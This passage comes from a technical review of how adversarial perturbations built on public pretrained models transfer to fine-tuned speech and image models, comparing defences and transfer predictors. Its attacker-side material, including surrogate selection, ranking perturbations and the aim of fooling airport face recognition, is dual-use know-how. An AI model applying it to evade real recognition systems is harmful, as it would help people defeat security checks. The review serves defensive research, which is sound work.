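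Reducing the shift in features also gave surprisingly little extra protection. For wav2vec 2.0 in Polish, the penalty cut the estimated squared shift by a factor of 9.5, but the error rate under attack fell only from 26.5% to 24.8%. Much of the shift probably had no effect on the transcript.

### Surrogates trained with the same defence

The harder test of the defence is an attack from a sibling trained the same way. Nafez and colleagues trained such siblings on audiobooks and used them as surrogates to attack children trained on short recordings by volunteers. When a child had been trained only on the parent's perturbations, this attack brought back most of the damage that the defence had prevented.

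Their answer was to train on perturbations that mix the parent's and child's gradients. Each perturbation takes ten steps. The first step gives the parent's gradient a weight of 95% and the child's 5%, and the weights shift gradually until they are equal at the last step. During training, a coin toss decides between a mixed perturbation and one built on the parent alone. The full loss is

$$L(f_t(x),y) + 4\,L(f_t(x+\delta),y) + 2.5\cdot\tfrac{1}{d}\|h_t(x+\delta)-h_b(x)\|_2^2$$

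where $f_t$ is the child. The training perturbations are about 1.8 times as large as those in the tests.

The table averages the word error rates over Polish and Portuguese and three recognisers.

| Training of the child | Clean speech | Attack from parent | Attack from surrogate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 12.9% | 91.4% | not reported |
| Ordinary adversarial fine-tuning | 17.2% | 37.6% | 45.0% |
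| Against the parent only | 15.2% | 23.0% | 56.7% |
| Against the parent, with feature penalty | 15.2% | 21.2% | 56.0% |
| TransferBreaker | 15.8% | 24.0% | 43.1% |

Mixing the gradients makes the defence almost 3 points worse against the parent's perturbations but about 13 points better against the surrogate's. Across all 12 children, TransferBreaker cut the error rate under attack from the parent to 27.8%, compared with 42.8% for ordinary adversarial fine-tuning. The error rate on clean speech rose from 16.4% to 18.9% with TransferBreaker and to 20.3% with the ordinary method. TransferBreaker's advantage over the ordinary method is solid against attacks from the parent but only 1.9 points against attacks from surrogates. The researchers didn't repeat the training runs, so the smaller difference could be chance.

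Attacks built with more knowledge of the child do more damage. The next table covers Whisper-medium and wav2vec 2.0 in the same two languages.

| Model used to build the attack | Child trained against the parent only | Child trained with TransferBreaker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 16.1% | 17.0% |
| Public parent | 24.7% | 25.9% |
| Surrogate, different data | 57.8% | 44.6% |
| Surrogate, same data | not reported | 49.1% |
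| The child itself | 65.6% | 57.8% |

For the child trained only against the parent, an attack from the parent adds 17% as many errors as a white-box attack, and an attack from the surrogate adds 84% as many. With this defence, attacks transfer poorly from parent to child but well between siblings. This makes sense because every developer who follows the recipe trains against the same public parent, which pushes their models in much the same direction. The defence therefore offers little protection against an attacker who can train a surrogate with the same recipe.

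With TransferBreaker, the surrogate's share falls to 68%. It rises to 79% if the surrogate was trained on the same data as the child and differs only in its random seed.

Training against the parent also leaves many shared weaknesses in place. The researchers used the gradients of both parent and child to attack a Polish Whisper-medium child that had this defence. They found perturbations that gave error rates of 70.0% on the parent and 63.3% on the child, close to the 65.8% from a white-box attack on the child alone. So perturbations that badly damage both models still exist, but the parent's gradient alone no longer leads to them.

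The 27.8% figure also makes the defence look slightly better than it is, because it comes from the paper's own attack. A version of that attack that randomly shifts, stretches or filters the audio at each step did better in all six comparisons, by 1.4 to 3.2 points. Building the perturbation on six checkpoints of the surrogate instead of one added about 2 points to the surrogate attack. These differences are too small to change the overall conclusion.

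TransferBreaker is slow to train. One pass through 30 hours of Polish took 5.2 hours for Whisper-medium, compared with 2.9 for ordinary adversarial fine-tuning and 0.4 for ordinary fine-tuning. Cleaning the audio before transcription avoids this training time but worked much worse. On Portuguese, a diffusion model that tries to remove perturbations raised the error rate on clean audio from 12.5% to 29.4%, and the error rate under attack was still 54.4%. An ordinary speech denoiser raised the clean error rate only to 14.2%, but the error rate under attack was 62.5%.

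### Adversarial fine-tuning of image models

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples*, tested several defences for image classifiers against universal perturbations built using public encoders. When they froze the encoder and adversarially trained only a linear head on traffic signs, the attacks still succeeded more than half the time on average. Making the head more robust apparently does little to fix the weaknesses of a frozen encoder.

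Training the whole network stopped the attacks, but it had a drawback. The table gives accuracy on STL10 for models fine-tuned from an encoder that was pretrained on ImageNet with SimCLR. The attack is Ban and Dong's, with a budget of 10/255.

| Training of the child | Clean accuracy | Under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 62.81% | not reported |
| Ordinary adversarial fine-tuning | 22.19% | 20.97% |
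| TRADES | 50.79% | 50.59% |
| Gen-AF | 68.69% | 65.48% |

TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the model's outputs for clean and perturbed inputs. With TRADES, the attack barely reduced the child's accuracy, and the child also made nearly all of the remaining errors on clean images. Gen-AF, Zhou and colleagues' method, gives the encoder a much lower learning rate than the head and tries to preserve the distances between images in feature space. It then uses clean images to fine-tune the layers that matter least for robustness.

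Gen-AF appears to improve clean accuracy by 5.9 points, but the baselines may be too weak. In a separate test of its first stage, raising the encoder's learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.01 lowered clean accuracy from 77.84% to 24.51%. A badly chosen learning rate could explain much of the poor result for ordinary adversarial fine-tuning. The attacks in these tests also came from public encoders, not from a surrogate trained with Gen-AF. In speech, attacks from a surrogate trained with the defence being tested did most to expose the weakness of training against the parent.

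Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders*, report a much larger drop in clean accuracy with Gen-AF, from 81.99% to 68.69%. The comparison seems mistaken, because the two figures come from different encoders. In the results of Zhou and colleagues, 81.99% is the accuracy of a model fine-tuned from an encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10, and 68.69% is that of a model fine-tuned from one pretrained on ImageNet.

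Lei and colleagues' defence, ZePAD, combines two adversarially fine-tuned encoders with a third trained only on clean local data, and weights them by their confidence. For parents pretrained on CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy averaged 0.1 points below the baseline on STL10 and 28.2 points above it on house numbers. But the baseline on house numbers was only 66.4%, while Ban and Dong's ordinarily fine-tuned ResNet-50 reached 97.4%. Most of the 28.2-point gain probably comes from training an extra encoder on the task, which a developer could do without any defence.

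Ban and Dong tested adversarial fine-tuning in the supplement to their 2022 paper. For models fine-tuned from the SimCLRv2 ResNet-50, it cut the average error rate under their strongest attack from 77.80% to 30.04%. Ten of the eleven attacks led to almost the same error rate against the defended models, between 28.8% and 30.8%, although their strength against undefended models varied widely. This suggests many of the errors were mistakes the defended models would also make on clean images. The supplement doesn't give the defended models' accuracy on clean images, but undefended models misclassified 13.6% of them, so the defence could have lowered clean accuracy by as much as 16 points.

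### Why the clean cost varies so much

In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) found that the accuracy lost to adversarial fine-tuning depends heavily on how the training begins. They fully fine-tuned six non-robust pretrained models on five datasets, using perturbations computed against the model being fine-tuned. When the perturbation budget was fixed at 4/255 from the start, some models hardly learned the task. A vision Transformer reached 6.4% clean accuracy on classifying aircraft types.

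The perturbations delay learning. In 50-epoch runs at this budget, validation accuracy first passed 5% around epoch 10 on everyday objects, around epoch 25 on cars and after epoch 30 on aircraft. Ngnawé and colleagues therefore trained on clean images for 12 epochs, raised the budget steadily until epoch 37 and then held it there. Averaged over all 30 combinations of parent and dataset, this schedule raised clean accuracy from 38.2% to 76.2% and accuracy under a white-box attack from 20.6% to 36.0%. In a comparison of two parents, the fixed budget had lowered clean accuracy by at least 10 points on every dataset relative to ordinary fine-tuning.

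A fixed budget may also have limited ordinary adversarial fine-tuning in the speech experiments. Nafez and colleagues doubled its training from four passes to eight, but didn't try a gradual start. The extra training lowered Whisper-medium's error rate in Polish only from 44.0% to 41.5%. The delay could be shorter in speech, since the parent models can already transcribe the language before fine-tuning. Still, a better schedule might improve this baseline and narrow TransferBreaker's lead.

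### Whether a robust parent protects its children

A developer could also start from a parent already trained to resist perturbations. To test this, Ban and Dong pretrained a robust ResNet-50, built perturbations on it and tried them on its children. The table gives average error rates under their strongest attack.

| Parent | Ordinary fine-tuning | Adversarial fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 77.80% | 30.04% |
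| Robust | 68.91% | 31.60% |

Starting from the robust parent helped a little with ordinary fine-tuning but not with adversarial fine-tuning. Even with ordinary fine-tuning, five of the eleven attacks caused more errors in the robust parent's children than in the ordinary parent's. Some of the extra errors could come from lower clean accuracy, which the supplement doesn't report for these children either.

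*Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (2023) found much the same with an encoder adversarially trained on ImageNet and a model derived from it for CIFAR-10. The adversarial training only slightly weakened the universal perturbation, and a larger perturbation budget overcame this defence. The training did not affect an attack that covers part of the image with a visible patch.

*Downstream Transfer Attack*, by contrast, reports a success rate of under 30% on fully fine-tuned children of a robust parent. These studies differ in the attack, the parent's architecture and the method of robust pretraining, and any of these differences could explain the disagreement. The result may also depend on how much of the parent the developer retrains, as inherited robustness did in *CARTL*.

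A robust parent has a clearer benefit when the child is fine-tuned adversarially and the attack is white-box. Ngnawé and colleagues fine-tuned an aircraft classifier from a robust ConvNeXt parent with a fixed budget of 4/255, and it reached 78.3% clean accuracy and 62.0% under attack. With an ordinary parent and the gradual schedule, clean accuracy was almost the same (78.4%), but accuracy under attack was only 38.0%. They didn't test perturbations built on either parent, so it is unclear whether the extra robustness reduces transfer.

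## How well transfer can be predicted

A developer who has fine-tuned a public model may want to know how often perturbations crafted on the original will fool the fine-tuned version. An attacker with several models to choose from wants to know which is the best surrogate. Someone who can try only once, such as a person hoping to get past a face recognition camera, wants to know whether one particular perturbation will work. A method can be good at one of these forecasts and useless for another. For example, a forecast that 40% of perturbations will transfer can be exactly right without identifying which ones will.

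### Gradient size, alignment and loss variability

Demontis and colleagues derived three measurable quantities from their first-order estimate. In the table, $\ell$ is the target's loss, $\hat\ell$ the surrogate's loss, and $\mathbb{E}_D$ an average over surrogates trained on different samples of data.

| Quantity | Formula | What it requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size of the target's gradient | $S = \lVert\nabla_x \ell\rVert_q$ | the target |
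| Gradient alignment | $R = \dfrac{\nabla_x \hat\ell^{\top}\, \nabla_x \ell}{\lVert\nabla_x \hat\ell\rVert_2\, \lVert\nabla_x \ell\rVert_2}$ | the surrogate and the target |
| Variability of the surrogate's loss | $V = \mathbb{E}_D[\hat\ell^{\,2}] - \mathbb{E}_D[\hat\ell\,]^2$ | several retrained surrogates |

They tested these quantities on two tasks, telling handwritten eights from nines and spotting malicious Android apps. For the digits, each target learned from 5,900 images and each surrogate from 5,900 others, and the researchers repeated this ten times. They trained several kinds of classifier, from support vector machines to small neural networks, each in a weakly and a strongly regularised version. (Regularisation penalises complicated solutions during training.)

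On the digits, the strongly regularised version of each classifier had smaller gradients and was harder to fool with a white-box attack. It was also the better surrogate, as expected from its less variable loss. Both differences had p-values below 0.01 for every kind of classifier. With ten repetitions, a two-sided test can give a p-value that low only if all ten agree. Gradient alignment correlated significantly with the ratio of the target's error under a transferred attack to its error under a white-box attack.

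Gradient size was a poor predictor of vulnerability across different kinds of classifier, since a weakly regularised logistic classifier had the largest gradients but wasn't the most vulnerable.

The researchers measured these correlations on pairs of models they had already attacked, and did not use them to forecast the success rate on other pairs. They also trained every model from scratch, so no two had a common parent. Andreina, Zimmer and Karame (2024), in *On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning against Transfer Attacks*, add that the experiments covered only two-class problems and no attacks designed to transfer. They argue that differences in the optimiser and learning-rate schedule also make gradients diverge. If so, two children with the same parent, data and fine-tuning method could still differ in how well their gradients align with the parent's.

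There is some evidence that gradient alignment causes transfer. *Reducing Adversarial Example* (2019) describes training models to have dissimilar gradients. Perturbations that fooled one model then tended not to fool the other.

Loss variability is the only one of the three quantities that an outsider can compute, and it doesn't differ between children when the surrogate is the parent. The same is true of any score computed from the parent alone, including the feature similarity that *Downstream Transfer Attack* uses to choose layers. Such a score can help an attacker choose a perturbation, but predicting which child is easier to fool requires some information about the children.

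### Forecasts from feature similarity

*The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025) tested whether the similarity between two networks, measured by centred kernel alignment (CKA), predicts how well attacks transfer between them. The study compared 20 public convolutional networks and transferred 14 variants of common attacks between them. The similarity scores covered a narrow range, from 0.32 to 0.57. No attack's success rate correlated consistently with similarity across the networks, and a second score that compared only layers at similar depths predicted success no better.

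They then trained a decision tree to predict the success rate from the similarity of two networks and the number of layers in each. They report over 90% accuracy for the Carlini-Wagner attacks and for attacks that need no gradients. But the average success rates of these attacks were all between 92% and 94%, with a standard deviation of about 3 points, so always guessing 93% would give a mean squared error of only about 0.001. The tree was not as accurate for untargeted projected gradient descent, where a forecast would have been much more useful because the success rate averaged 46% with a standard deviation of 19 points.

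The test was also easier than making predictions for a new network. Klause and Bunzel randomly assigned 80% of the data to fitting and 20% to testing, so the same networks could appear in both. The number of layers largely identifies a network, so the tree could have learned that attacks on one large network succeed 87% of the time on average and attacks on one small network 68%.

The success rates look odd because attacks succeeded about 87% of the time on the network they were built on, but several succeeded 94% of the time on other networks. Some of these attacks make the smallest change that works, which usually transfers poorly. Many of the recorded successes may therefore have come from something other than the perturbation, such as the networks' ordinary mistakes.

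Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, build a testing framework on these results. They argue that nobody can test every possible surrogate, so a developer should choose more than two, and preferably five or more, that differ in their similarity to the model under test. At least one should have a CKA score of about 0.55 or more, and at least one a score of about 0.35 or less. They propose using regression to estimate risk from the test results, but they don't specify or fit a regression model, and they report no experiments.

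These thresholds would be hard to apply to a parent and child. The score appears to average over all pairs of layers, including early layers compared with late ones, so even a network compared with itself would score below 1. For a child with a frozen encoder, the score would mostly reflect how much the encoder's own layers resemble one another. Testing with several different surrogates is still sensible, since the speech defence held up against the parent but not against a sibling.

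### Which surrogate to use

An attacker could rank surrogates by robustness, which can be measured without access to the target. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) tested this with 68 defended image classifiers, ranked by accuracy under a white-box attack and divided into ten groups. The correlation between robustness and transfer ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, depending on the attack, and the paper concludes that robustness is not a significant factor.

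With only ten groups, a correlation of 0.5 could easily be chance. But a weak correlation can also hide a strong nonlinear relationship. In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) attacked Swin-B, a Transformer classifier, with adversarial examples made on each of several versions of one ResNet-50. The versions differed in the size of the perturbations used in adversarial training.

| Training budget of the surrogate | Success rate on Swin-B |
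| --- | --- |
| None | 41.2% |
| 0.5/255 | 88.4% |
| 1/255 | 86.0% |
| 2/255 | 78.4% |
| 4/255 | 62.2% |
| 8/255 | 44.4% |

A small amount of adversarial training more than doubled the success rate, but nearly all of that benefit disappeared with a large amount. The training budget clearly affects success, yet the correlation between the two across these six surrogates is only about −0.46.

The ranking also differs between datasets. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary surrogate reached 83.9%, while two robust ones reached 29.1% and 24.9%. The reason for the reversal is unclear because the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 attacks used different budgets (16/255 and 8/255, respectively), images and targets.

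None of these rankings covers surrogates from the target's own family, where an attacker would have to choose between the parent model and various siblings they fine-tuned themselves. The best-surrogate bound in the deepfake study doesn't help with that choice because it relies on the target's own scores.

### One perturbation against one target

Katzir and Elovici (2021) argue in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* that it is practically impossible to predict whether a given perturbation will fool an unseen model. They have in mind attackers who must not fail. For example, even an 80% chance of fooling an airport's face recognition system would be too low for someone who can't risk being caught.

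In their main experiments, the attacker knows everything about the target except its weights. The researchers trained one surrogate and 100 targets that differed only in their random starting weights. They built 100 perturbations for each image and recorded the share of targets that each perturbation fooled. One experiment used 1,000 handwritten digits, and another used 100 CIFAR-10 images. In a third, they tried the digit perturbations on 100 random forests, which are collections of decision trees.

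| Surrogate and targets | Average share of targets fooled | Standard deviation, all perturbations | Standard deviation within one image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits, convolutional networks | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 networks | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| Digits, random forests as targets | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.13 |

On the digits, nearly all the variation in transfer was between images. Perturbations made from most images fooled few or no networks, but those from some images fooled many. Katzir and Elovici see this as a sign that transfer is local and hard to predict, but it also means an attacker could learn which images to use.

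The figures in the table give a rough idea of how much an attacker could learn. If the average success rate is $\bar p$, the variance of individual yes-or-no outcomes is $\bar p(1-\bar p)$. If the success rates of different perturbations have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, knowing each perturbation's rate accounts for this fraction of the variance:

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}$$

This is about 44% for the convolutional networks on digits and 71% for the random forests. It is 88% for CIFAR-10, but that figure is doubtful because it would require most perturbations to fool either almost all the targets or almost none, and the paper describes perfect transfer as extremely rare.

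An attacker who knows the target's training recipe could estimate these rates by training similar models and trying each perturbation on them. The resulting predictions would be much better than guessing but still far from certain, since very few digits had an average success rate of 0.8 or more. The attacker's models have to resemble the target. Success rates on the convolutional networks and the random forests had a correlation of only 0.24.

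Katzir and Elovici conclude that lab tests can't help predict transfer, partly because of an experiment with two surrogates that differed only in their starting weights. Matching perturbations from the two had the same outcome 80% of the time, but only 27% of the time once the researchers excluded those that fooled no targets. Agreement of 27% would be worse than chance if it included shared failures, so the figure is probably the share of successes that the two surrogates had in common. On that reading, if a perturbation from one surrogate succeeded, its counterpart from the other had about a 43% chance of succeeding too. But the experiment compares different perturbations, so it doesn't test how well a finished perturbation's record on many lab models predicts its success on a new one.

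Two features of the design may also make transfer look less predictable than it would be for fine-tuned models. First, the attack, a white-box version of HopSkipJump, leaves perturbations very close to the surrogate's decision boundary, where a small shift in the boundary can undo them. Demontis and colleagues note that perturbed inputs tend to transfer better when the surrogate misclassifies them with high confidence. Second, the targets started from different random weights, which Katzir and Elovici consider a major source of the unpredictability. Fine-tuned versions of one foundation model all start from the same weights, but the study didn't include fine-tuned models, so it is still unclear whether this makes single outcomes easier to predict.

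*Ranking the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Levy, Amit and colleagues, 2022), a later paper co-authored by Elovici, ranks adversarial examples by how likely they are to transfer. It considers an attacker who can't test perturbations on the victim because every attempt risks detection. This attacker may not need a particular image to work. It can be enough to choose the candidate with the highest expected success from many images, or from many perturbations of one image. Certainty may still be out of reach, but that is less reassuring for a defender if an attacker can rank the candidates.

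### Alignment in groups and in single images

Jiang and Chen measured gradient alignment for groups of models and for single images to explain the effect of input diversity, a popular addition to attacks. Input diversity randomly resizes and pads the image at each step, so that the perturbation depends less on fine details of the surrogate. On ImageNet, it raised the average success rate from 44.0% to 58.6% with an ordinary surrogate, but lowered it from 76.0% to 65.7% with a robust one.

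Gradient alignment, measured as the cosine between the signs of the surrogate's and target's gradients, changed in the same directions as transfer. With mild resizing, input diversity raised the cosine by 0.0053 on average for the ordinary surrogate, with a clear increase in all three pairs of surrogate and target. For robust surrogates, it lowered the cosine by 0.0004, with a clear change in only two of nine pairs. Jiang and Chen rightly don't treat such a tiny decrease as an explanation for a loss of ten points or more.

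Alignment at the clean image did not help predict transfer for single images. The change in alignment did not differ significantly in any of eight pairs between images whose outcome flipped with input diversity and images whose outcome stayed the same. The median correlation was 0.02, which isn't very surprising because the measurement covers only the first of ten steps.

Measurements taken over the whole attack predicted transfer better. The change in average alignment over the ten steps had a median correlation of 0.22 with whether an image flipped, and the correlation was significant in all eight pairs. A measure based on the target's margin, which is how far the correct class leads the others, reached 0.34, but that accounts for only about 12% of the variance. Both measures require access to the target at every step, and the margin is closely related to the outcome itself, so neither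 would help an outsider predict transfer.

The study also tests a predictor that needs only the surrogate. Local gradient consistency measures how much the surrogate's gradient $g$ turns when the image changes slightly:

$$\mathrm{LGC}(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\cos\left(g(x),\, g(x+\xi_k)\right)$$

where each $\xi_k$ is random noise of at most 1/255 per pixel. Jiang and Chen set a threshold of 0.92, above which an attacker should switch input diversity off. Before running the test, they froze their predictions and stored a cryptographic hash of them, which would reveal any later change. They report that the rule predicted the direction of the effect on seven new ImageNet surrogates. On CIFAR-100, where the effect was tiny, it was right for only three of seven, and it had no measured advantage over simply knowing how the surrogate had been trained.

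A second rule, derived from a mathematical model of the gradients, gave the right direction for all eight surrogates used to form it, but for only two of seven new surrogates.

### Testing a predictor on fine-tuned models

None of the predictors in the table was tested on children of one parent, so none was tested on new children either.

| Predictor | Needs the target? | Tested on children of one parent? | Tested on new models? |
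| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient size and alignment (Demontis and colleagues) | yes | no | no |
| Loss variability (Demontis and colleagues) | no | no | no |
| CKA and number of layers (Klause and Bunzel) | yes | no | no, only on a random share of the data |
| White-box robustness of the surrogate (*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*) | no | no | no |
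| Local gradient consistency (Jiang and Chen) | no | no | yes, on seven surrogates |

A suitable experiment could start with three parents, six downstream tasks and three fine-tuning methods, say linear probing, LoRA and full fine-tuning. With five random seeds per combination, this makes 270 children. Researchers could fit their predictors to the children of two parents on four of the tasks, which is 120 models. The other 150, held out for testing, would be the children of those two parents on the remaining tasks and all the children of the third parent. All five seeds of a combination should be on the same side of the split, because a predictor could otherwise do well by reusing the success rate of an almost identical sibling. The researchers should publish their predictions before they attack any of the 150.

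The repeated seeds also show how accurate a forecast based on the recipe could be at best. Suppose average success rates have a standard deviation of 20 points between recipes and 5 points between seeds of the same recipe. A forecast based only on the recipe could then explain at most 400/425, or 94%, of the variance. If the standard deviation between seeds were also 20 points, the limit would be 50%, even with a perfect understanding of how data, model size and fine-tuning method affect transfer.

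The fine-tuned models need to be tested against several attacks, because the deepfake experiments found that the most important similarity between models depended on the attack. A reasonable set would include attacks on the first layer, attacks on the final features and attacks from a sibling (another model fine-tuned from the same foundation model), at two or more budgets. Researchers should leave at least one attack out of the fitting. Adding many similar attacks provides less information than their number suggests. In one analysis by Jiang and Chen, ten attacks provided about as much information as four or five independent ones.

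The success rate also needs a definition that works for every attack. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes the most popular measure, the fooling rate, which counts only perturbations that already fool the surrogate. This doesn't work for an attack on the parent's features, because the parent may not output labels. Measuring success over the images that the child classifies correctly without an attack avoids the problem.

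Each kind of forecast needs its own score and a simple baseline to beat. For average success rates, the score could be the typical error in percentage points, and the baseline could be the average for versions fine-tuned with the same method. For the choice of surrogate, the score could be how much lower an attacker's success rate is with the predicted surrogate than with the best one, and the baseline could be always using the foundation model. For single perturbations, about 80% of those given an 80% chance of success should succeed. The baseline for these forecasts should account for how often each image's perturbations fool other fine-tuned versions, because otherwise a predictor that only identifies easy images would seem to capture something about the target.

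Studies should also report results separately for predictors that use the child's weights and those that use only public facts. A developer who has the weights can run the known attacks on the child directly, so a forecast is most useful to a developer who hasn't trained the child yet, or to an outsider who will never have access to it.
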